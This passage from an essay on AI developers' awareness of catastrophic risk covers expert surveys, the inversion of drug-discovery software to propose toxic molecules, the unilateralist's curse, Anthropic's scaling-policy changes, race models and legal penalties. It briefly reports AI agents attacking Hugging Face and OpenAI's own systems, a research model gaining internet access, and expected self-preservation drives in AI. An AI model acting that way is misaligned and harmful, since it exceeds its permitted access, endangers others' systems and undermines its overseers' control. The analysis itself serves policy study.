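(The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which misstates its own results.)

People who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

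Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The survey can't establish this, because people already worried have more reason to read the safety literature. Safety researchers also complicate the comparison, because they learn the term "scalable oversight" at work and made up perhaps a third of the only about 25 respondents who knew it well.

People can also understand a danger without knowing the jargon. About half of the survey's respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although only 37% had done more than hear of the term for this idea. Many of these experts had never studied catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

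A much larger survey was published in March 2026, though its respondents answered in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers. Asked what worried them most, 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use. These figures don't measure awareness, because a researcher who worries most about unemployment may still know the extinction argument well.

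The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* seem far more alarmed. Assuming business as usual, they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But their threshold for a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than the end of human control. None of these three surveys focused on the people who decide whether to train or release a powerful model.

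The evidence about China is even thinner. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which was in English, only 8% of the respondents who named a country worked there. There are better signs of awareness among officials and laboratory heads. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China has begun to discuss catastrophic risks from frontier AI more concretely, and in February 2025 it launched its own counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction from AI, includes a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists the heads of two state-backed laboratories, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, among the country's most vocal scientists on safety. It is harder to tell what engineers at Chinese companies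 know.

Developers outside the largest companies are the most numerous group. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face held 1.57 million repositories of generative AI models in November 2024, up from 160,000 in January 2023. Most of the people behind these repositories probably could not cause a catastrophe if they tried. The paper, a write-up of a meeting of more than 45 experts, lists mainly practical difficulties for developers who use open models: safety tools that duplicate each other or don't work together, and new uses that appear faster than anyone can update the safeguards. Such developers may know they need safeguards but lack the time or money to install them.

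### The drug-discovery researchers

The clearest case of an unaware developer is Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts that in 2020, a Swiss government laboratory running a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to give a talk on how people could misuse this kind of software.

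In a 2022 commentary, Ekins, the company's chief executive, and three co-authors wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us" (excerpted in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*). They had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, and their software already predicted which molecules would be toxic so that they could avoid them. They were vaguely aware of security concerns about dangerous chemicals, but thought these did not apply to people who worked only on computers.

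To prepare the talk, Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina tested whether their software could look for harmful molecules instead of helpful ones. Within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made any of them. The result made both men uncomfortable, and they wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules.

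These researchers had the expertise to see the danger and no wish to hurt anyone, but they had no reason to think about misuse until a single invitation gave them one. They then changed their behaviour by stopping the experiment and leaving technical details out of their paper, and they promised to restrict access to any models they later offered to outsiders. But they gave up very little by stopping, because the test was a side project for a conference and no product depended on it. A frontier developer that learns of a danger a week before a release would have to give up much more.

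Ekins's slides list ten recommendations for the field. One is more ethics teaching for computing students, and another is training company scientists to recognise "dual use", meaning that the same work can serve good or harmful ends. A third is for authors to disclose potential dual uses when they publish. Several others would control who can use the software, for example through waiting lists, so even this team did not expect awareness to be enough.

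### Which ways of informing change behaviour

Professional training reaches people before they have a product to defend. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, begins with the drug-discovery case and praises iGEM, a genetic engineering competition that trains 6,000 students a year to consider the social context of their projects. The essay doesn't report how those students behave later, when they work in laboratories. It argues that training alone will not solve the problem, because most researchers have no incentive to think about security and their employers reward them for other things.

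Funders and publishers can require researchers to write about the effects of their work. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, already has a "broader impacts" criterion, which the essay would extend to security. But researchers can list only the harms they think of. If someone had asked Ekins's team in 2019 for a general statement on its software's impact, the team would presumably have written about curing diseases. A specific question, such as "How could someone use this to make a weapon?", would have done more to reveal the danger, and an outside reader with a background in security might have done even more.

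Some evidence suggests that outside readers help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has set up groups to advise on the legal, ethical and dual-use aspects of some programmes while its managers are still designing them. According to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, these groups have influenced both the calls for funding and the conduct of the research. The essay gives no examples, so it is unclear how large the changes were.

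Researchers have studied direct argument more closely, at least its effect on opinions. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Agreement with safety concerns rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance.

A longer event had a clearer effect on a more willing audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a short talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, followed by a conversation that included counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten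 who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and his audience was unusual, with a median estimate of around 50% before he began. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in October 2023. Still, we would expect this pattern if argument mainly helps people who have not heard it before. Neither Field nor Kestin and Soares checked whether anyone later acted differently.

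The best evidence that informing developers can change their behaviour is historical. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. The scientists gave up research they wanted to do, but it probably helped that they belonged to one profession and that their rivals were stopping too, so the case doesn't show whether a company could be persuaded to act alone.

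Reports of incidents and near misses can also change what people do. In the early 2000s, after two published studies raised fears of helping makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and to ask outsiders for advice. The drug-discovery commentary also reported a near miss. Ekins lists a White House briefing, a call from the FBI and a long series of invitations among its results. Chemists still use it as a warning, for example in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug research. Despite this attention, it would take a survey of other drug companies to learn whether any changed their software. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident describe a specific failure that other developers can look for in their own tests, but whether any have changed their practices is also an open question.

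### Developers who know the arguments and reject them

Some people have heard the case for catastrophic risk and think it is wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the most decorated researchers in AI, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at less than 1%, according to Field. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in Grace and colleagues' survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He also thinks such talk distracts from more urgent problems.

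A developer with these views is a good-faith sceptic and falls outside the three types. It has looked at the argument and can explain what it thinks is wrong with it, so it isn't careless in the sense of being unaware, and it isn't avoiding finding out. Nor is it knowingly accepting a danger, because it doesn't believe the danger is there. A court might still call it negligent if its belief was unreasonable.

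Disagreement about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, is often of this kind. More than 1,800 people signed a 2023 letter saying that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". François and colleagues defend this view with an analogy from computer security, where most experts think that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. The analogy holds only if defenders can respond as quickly as attackers. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but there is no equivalent repair for people exposed to a new disease. Repeating that AI is dangerous would not change either side's mind.

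Evidence about the specific step a sceptic doubts might change their mind. Van Erven complains that nobody has specified a mechanism, so a concrete demonstration should count for more with him than another survey of probabilities. But demonstrations can't safely answer every doubt. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a weapons scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate drug-discovery software without proof that it makes weapons easier to develop. The obvious way to get that proof would be to continue from where Ekins and Urbina stopped, which no responsible researcher should do. Some disagreements will therefore have to stay unresolved, and people will need to make decisions anyway.

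### The unilateralist's curse

Because of the unilateralist's curse, a few mistaken sceptics can do as much damage as a few careless developers. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous step is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

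Better information helps less than one might hope. If it halves each developer's chance of error to 5%, the chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead only falls to 40%. To reduce the group's risk to the 10% that a single developer would pose, each would need an error rate of about 1%. A campaign that persuades most sceptics can therefore leave much of the danger in place, because those it fails to persuade will still go ahead.

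A majority vote works far better in this example. If the ten developers vote and all respect the result, the dangerous step goes ahead only if at least six of them are wrong, which happens about once in 6,800 cases. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that, without a vote, developers can pool their evidence, or each can ask whether a majority of the others would approve. If they rely on individual thresholds instead, these may have to be much stricter. In one version of the model, the best threshold for four agents is one standard deviation of error above zero.

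These figures all assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed safety test, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, where they are always wrong together, the chance that someone goes ahead falls back to 10%, but a vote no longer helps because the majority is also wrong 10% of the time.

Voting has practical problems too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only those able to take the step may vote, the vote excludes anyone who thought the ability too dangerous to develop. In AI, that would exclude researchers who refuse to build advanced systems and include the companies most confident about building them. A participant may also want a vote but intend to go ahead whatever the result.

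A more basic objection is that people who act alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group might not have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that more of it was useful. The historical record is also a less reliable guide to catastrophic risk, because a society can learn from a bad leak or a failed invention and carry on, whereas one mistake that ends human control of AI would outweigh any number of earlier successes.

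### Side effects of warnings

People who warn about a powerful technology also reveal that it is powerful. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented force, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after new information convinced him that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then the work no longer depended on him.

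Warnings about AI carry the same double message. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* argues that key employees at Chinese AI companies may learn from Western essays both that human-level AI could arrive soon and that it might be hard to control. A reader who believes only the first has a reason to speed up. Ekins reports that his commentary also prompted companies, institutes and government organisations to get in touch about collaborations and "business ideas".

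The other worry is that a warning will reach someone who wants to cause harm. In his slides, Ekins says that publishing led to more engagement with dual use, but he also asks, "should it have even happened?" One argument for publishing is that hundreds of companies were using similar software, and silence would have left them as unaware as his own had been. Another is that someone who knows a weapon is possible is still far from having one, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's comments suggest. Neither argument justifies publishing a method, because developers can learn what kind of misuse they need to look for without instructions.

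The decision to publish a warning is open to the unilateralist's curse, because it takes only one person who thinks the benefits outweigh the dangers. Ekins's team also relied on the judgement of others. The Swiss laboratory reviewed and approved the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed details beyond those the team had already censored. The process took five months, which is reasonable for a danger nobody is yet exploiting but too slow if other developers are about to make the same mistake. In that case, it would be better to contact them privately first.

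Removing sensitive data from a dataset does not always keep it hidden. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) tested ways to share chemical data without helping people build models of dangerous substances. Models could still extrapolate to the sensitive data after it was removed. Adding deliberate errors to the sensitive data made the models' predictions there less accurate.

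## Judging whether a known danger was accepted, and why

Some developers agree with warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and have decided to keep building it. More information is unlikely to change what they do. Whether they are reckless depends on their reasons for continuing.

### Three tests for recklessness

For an AI company, the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness suggests three things to look for:

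1. a statement by the people in charge that they believe the risk is large;
2. a decision to go ahead with the work that creates the risk;
3. a justification that outsiders can examine, and that turns out to be inadequate.

A stated belief isn't always sincere. An executive might exaggerate the danger to make a product sound powerful, or play it down before selling shares. Statements are more convincing when lying could be punished, as in a filing to a securities regulator, or when the speaker gives something up, as an employee does by resigning.

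The belief and the decision also have to be about the same danger. A company that fears the models of 2028 is not reckless merely because it sells a weaker model in 2026, but it may be reckless if it uses that model, or the money from selling it, to build the ones it fears.

Outsiders can examine a justification only if it makes claims that could be false. For example, they can use evidence to argue about "our competitors would release this within six months", but they have no way to check "we take safety seriously". If a company admits to a large risk and gives no reason for accepting it, outsiders have little choice but to call the company reckless.

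### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published both its fears about AI and its reasons for building it, so outsiders can apply all three tests. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This amounted to a promise to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, even if Anthropic's competitors did not.

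Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do, and separately lists those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally.

The two lists differ most on AI that could automate the work of top research teams. The industry list includes a strong argument that such a model would not make a catastrophe much more likely, even if state-backed groups used or stole it. Anthropic's own list is mostly activities, such as ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development and published risk reports. The company could do everything on its list and still have a model that a hostile state could steal.

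Anthropic says it gave up the promise because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. The company says this had not yet happened when it made the change, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

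Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement of the new version. Its tests for dangerous capabilities were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not establish from those tests that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. A single company probably could not implement some of the strictest safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

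### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. It calls a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. | It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
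| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if it needs to. |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less. | It will make a significant effort to match the measure, but will not necessarily delay. |

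Anthropic had a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards in mind when it rewrote the policy, but none of these situations is that kind of race.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in place by July, keeps the three commitments and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. When Anthropic first made a change of this kind, in April, it said it had always been free to pause and was only making that clearer. But every AI company is free to pause, so outsiders learn little from this about what Anthropic will do.

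The commitments became more relevant in November, when, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said its newest released model probably had not met the threshold. A few days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

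Even with a highly capable model, Anthropic has promised to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors are demonstrably safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not seem to think it has a clear lead. He writes that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### Applying the tests to Anthropic

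Anthropic's leaders believe the danger is large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the risks serious, including the risk of losing control of AI systems. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that is more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

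Anthropic has also decided to proceed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants it to go more slowly. The risky decision is to keep building more powerful systems and to let AI do more of the work. If METR is right that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, it would be hard to call Anthropic reckless merely for releasing them.

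Version 3.0 of the policy requires Anthropic to justify its decision if it thinks AI is imposing a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because other companies' systems would be dangerous anyway. In its risk report, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the danger from other companies' systems is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

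These rules give outsiders specific claims to challenge. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who are supposed to have roughly the same access as an employee. But Anthropic decides whether the industry-wide risk is high enough for the rules to apply, so an outsider who thinks they should have applied may have little to examine.

### Critics and defenders of the change

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement and that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Some signatories have commercial interests in AI, such as a co-founder of Hugging Face and a co-founder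 of xAI who now runs another AI company.

Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, but it announced the change, published its reasons and kept the old versions online, so the signatories' word "quietly" is inaccurate. The critics have a better argument about the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. Investors who paid for rapid growth have a reason to oppose a long pause, so competition may not be the only pressure on the company.

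*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. A false promise could do harm, because governments might not act on a danger if they believed a company had agreed to stop. Anthropic had also never claimed that the promise was irrevocable. Earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

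Critics can accept all of this and still object that a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would be expensive, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. People who trusted the company because of the old promise now have less reason to, even if the new policy describes its intentions more accurately.

GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for Summer 2026 found that four companies had weakened such commitments. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, so the institute is not a neutral source, but anyone can check whether a company has changed the wording of a commitment. The companies' reasons are harder to determine, because they may have copied one another or responded separately to the same pressures.

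### When "someone worse" is a good reason

Anthropic's main defence is that if it stopped alone, somebody worse would take the lead. Amodei's version is about authoritarian states, which he says must not build powerful AI first, whereas the company's policy is about rivals with weak safeguards. For the defence to justify a large risk, four things have to be true:

1. If the company stopped, someone else would soon build a comparable system.
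2. That system would be considerably more dangerous.
3. The company reduces the total risk by continuing, even after counting the risk from its own systems and any extra haste it causes in others.
4. It has no safer way to achieve the same thing, such as a joint slowdown.

Companies usually argue for the first two, but the third can easily fail even when both are true. Suppose a company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 20% chance. If the company stops, the risk is 20%. If it continues with an even chance of finishing first, and the first system built prevents the other from being built, the risk is the average of the two, 15%, so continuing is safer. But if the competition makes the rival hurry and raises its risk to 30%, the average is 20%, the same as if the company had stopped.

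The defence is weaker if both systems get built and either could independently cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, so the company makes the world more dangerous by continuing. It could still justify continuing by making its rival safer, but it would have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to about 11% just to offset the risk it adds.

These numbers are invented, but they help explain why Amodei puts so much weight on influencing other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

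Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even the best safety practices are "woefully inadequate", which would make this a bad trade. Amodei writes in a footnote that a company can have some of this influence without leading, so the Race to the Top is a weak argument for staying at the very front.

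The strongest disagreement is about whether a joint slowdown is possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland therefore also accepts that a worse competitor can be a reason to build, but only after a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown.

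Every competitor can use the same defence, because it requires only a belief that the others are worse. If five companies each think they are the most responsible, at least four are wrong, but all five can sincerely give that belief as their reason for continuing. An American company can cite its American rivals and then Chinese companies, and a Chinese company can cite American ones.

It is more useful to ask what a company would do if its excuse disappeared. A company that continues only because of its rivals should welcome a joint slowdown that everyone can verify, and should slow down on its own when it is far ahead. Anthropic has promised to delay in some cases of this kind, and Amodei supports laws that would bind his own company. These are good signs, but they don't show that Anthropic lowers the total risk by continuing. Anthropic knows of the danger and has chosen to proceed, so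 whether it is reckless depends on its effect on other developers, which nobody has estimated convincingly.

### The 2016 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, explains how a race can push well-informed teams into taking large risks. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

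| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and there is no disaster | 1 |
| Another team wins and there is no disaster | 1 − *e* |
| There is a disaster, whoever wins | 0 |

Enmity, written *e* in the model, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A team at 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team at 1 considers a rival building safe AI as bad as a disaster. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would correspond to a high *e*.

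The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*, and the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. The follower's expected payoff from doing this is at most *s* − Δ, because it gets 1 if its AI is safe and 0 otherwise. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

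*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is its lead, Δ, divided by the enmity, *e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Reducing enmity to 0.4 lowers the chance to 50%, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. In the first two cases the leader would like to be safer, but the follower would then overtake it.

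Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Information about capabilities also tends to increase the danger. If teams don't even know their own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of 1 and μ/(*ne*). The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1, assuming fully informed teams settle on the safest equilibrium.

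| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about the standings both choose complete safety, because giving up safety gains them too little. Once they can see the standings, they cut safety whenever the race is close. A team that sees it is far ahead has no need to cut safety, but it was already completely safe, so seeing the standings reduces safety overall.

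This result is about knowing how capable one's rivals are, so it suggests a problem with publishing detailed comparisons of progress, and with policies like Anthropic's that require a company to work out where its competitors stand. It isn't an argument against telling developers that AI is dangerous, because every team in the model already knows the odds of disaster.

The model assumes that only one team wins, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that safety always slows teams by the same amount, whereas other models include cases where that slowdown shrinks. It also leaves out government and any way for teams to make agreements. Its exact percentages therefore mean little for real companies, but the main mechanism requires only a close race and teams that strongly dislike losing.

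### A race with human players

Real people might behave differently from the teams in a mathematical model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a race in which they could choose to develop unsafely. Their regressions included 338 participants. The maximum risk to a player's own result was 10%, 60% or 90%.

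The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. They then explored the data and found that participants made more unsafe choices when their rivals had done so and when they themselves were falling behind. This fits the common view of AI races, but searching the data afterwards gives researchers many chances to find a pattern that is only luck. Researchers should preregister this prediction and test it on new players.

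If this holds up, it would extend the 2016 model, in which teams choose at the same time and so cannot react to each other. One unsafe decision could set off others, and a company that is losing would be the most likely to make the first. Letting companies see when their rivals are acting safely would then help.

The experiment also differs from the AI race in that each player bore the risk they took, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm even people who had no part in the decision. An AI company therefore has less reason to be careful than these players did, unless its staff care about everyone else.

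### Whether corner-cutters are less competent

All this would matter less if companies that neglect safety were also bad at building AI, because they would seldom reach the frontier. The "someone worse" defence would also be weaker, since a careless rival that could not catch up would pose little threat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superintelligence, reject this hope on their *If Anyone Builds It* website, citing Volkswagen and Boeing. Volkswagen's cheating even took considerable skill, because its engineers wrote software that detected when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions only then.

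The same examples show that markets punish carelessness once it comes to light. Volkswagen paid heavily after regulators discovered the cheating, but that took years, and Boeing's problems became obvious only after people had died. An AI company may likewise suffer for small failures, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked its own systems, and learn from them. But it could be excellent at avoiding small failures and still run a large risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, because the market won't punish it for that risk until the catastrophe happens.

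Yudkowsky and Soares's argument supports one part of a defence that they would surely reject as a whole. If reckless companies can be highly capable, one of them might overtake a developer that stops.

### Voluntary pauses

Stopping work is better evidence of restraint than promising to stop. OpenAI paused work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, and that it now runs frontier training without live internet access.

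The September pause was short, but it led to a specific change that addressed the problem. In July, by contrast, OpenAI restarted its evaluations within days of finding an intruder on its network. However, both pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face, while state attorneys general were asking questions, so it is hard to separate the company's own caution from outside pressure. They are also weak evidence about whether OpenAI would stop for months over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

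Anthropic's delay is closer to that case. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text.) He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Nothing in the appendix on competitors seems to have required the delay, so it is some evidence that Anthropic will use its freedom to pause.

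Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project's model predicts that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Lifland's group expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted the wait as an experiment. In the AI Futures Project's model, keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same model, so the two estimates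 would share any mistakes in it.

Besides delaying dangerous capabilities, a company could use a six-week wait to fix a security flaw or to find a problem with a model's behaviour before training a larger one. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The available estimates suggest that the measures Anthropic has taken on its own would gain a few weeks. He expects the rest to come from coordination among companies and governments, so his case for continuing depends heavily on that coordination.

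## Rules and penalties for developers who accept the danger

A reckless developer already knows the danger, so a warning gives it no new information. It usually continues because stopping would let a rival overtake it. A law can remove that reason by binding the rival too. Senator Adam Schiff applies this reasoning to independent monitors inside AI companies, arguing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that it takes legislation to make every company accept them.

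The 2016 race model has no government, but it is easy to add a legal minimum safety level. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the highest safety level at which the leader could still win was 0.2. If a law forces both teams to choose at least 0.85, the follower can gain at most 0.15 by being less safe than the leader, which is not enough to close a gap of 0.2. The leader can choose complete safety and still win, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to zero.

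If the law bound only the leader, and the leader chose the minimum, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.65, and the chance of disaster would be about 35%. That is much lower than 80%, but the leader would lose a race it would otherwise have won. A leading company therefore has a strong reason to fight a rule that applies only to itself, and less reason to fight one that also covers its rivals.

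### Duties, penalties and liability

Suppose a developer wants to skip a test of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The law can respond at three points:

- **Before release**, it can require the test, bring in outside auditors or evaluators who work inside the company, and let a regulator block the model if the results are bad.
- **After a breach**, it can fine the developer for skipping the test, even if the model turns out to be harmless.
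- **After harm**, it can let the victims sue if someone uses the model to make a weapon.

A regulator with the power to block a release can stop it directly. Fines and lawsuits can only deter the developer, so their effect depends on what it expects to gain and lose.

### When a fine deters

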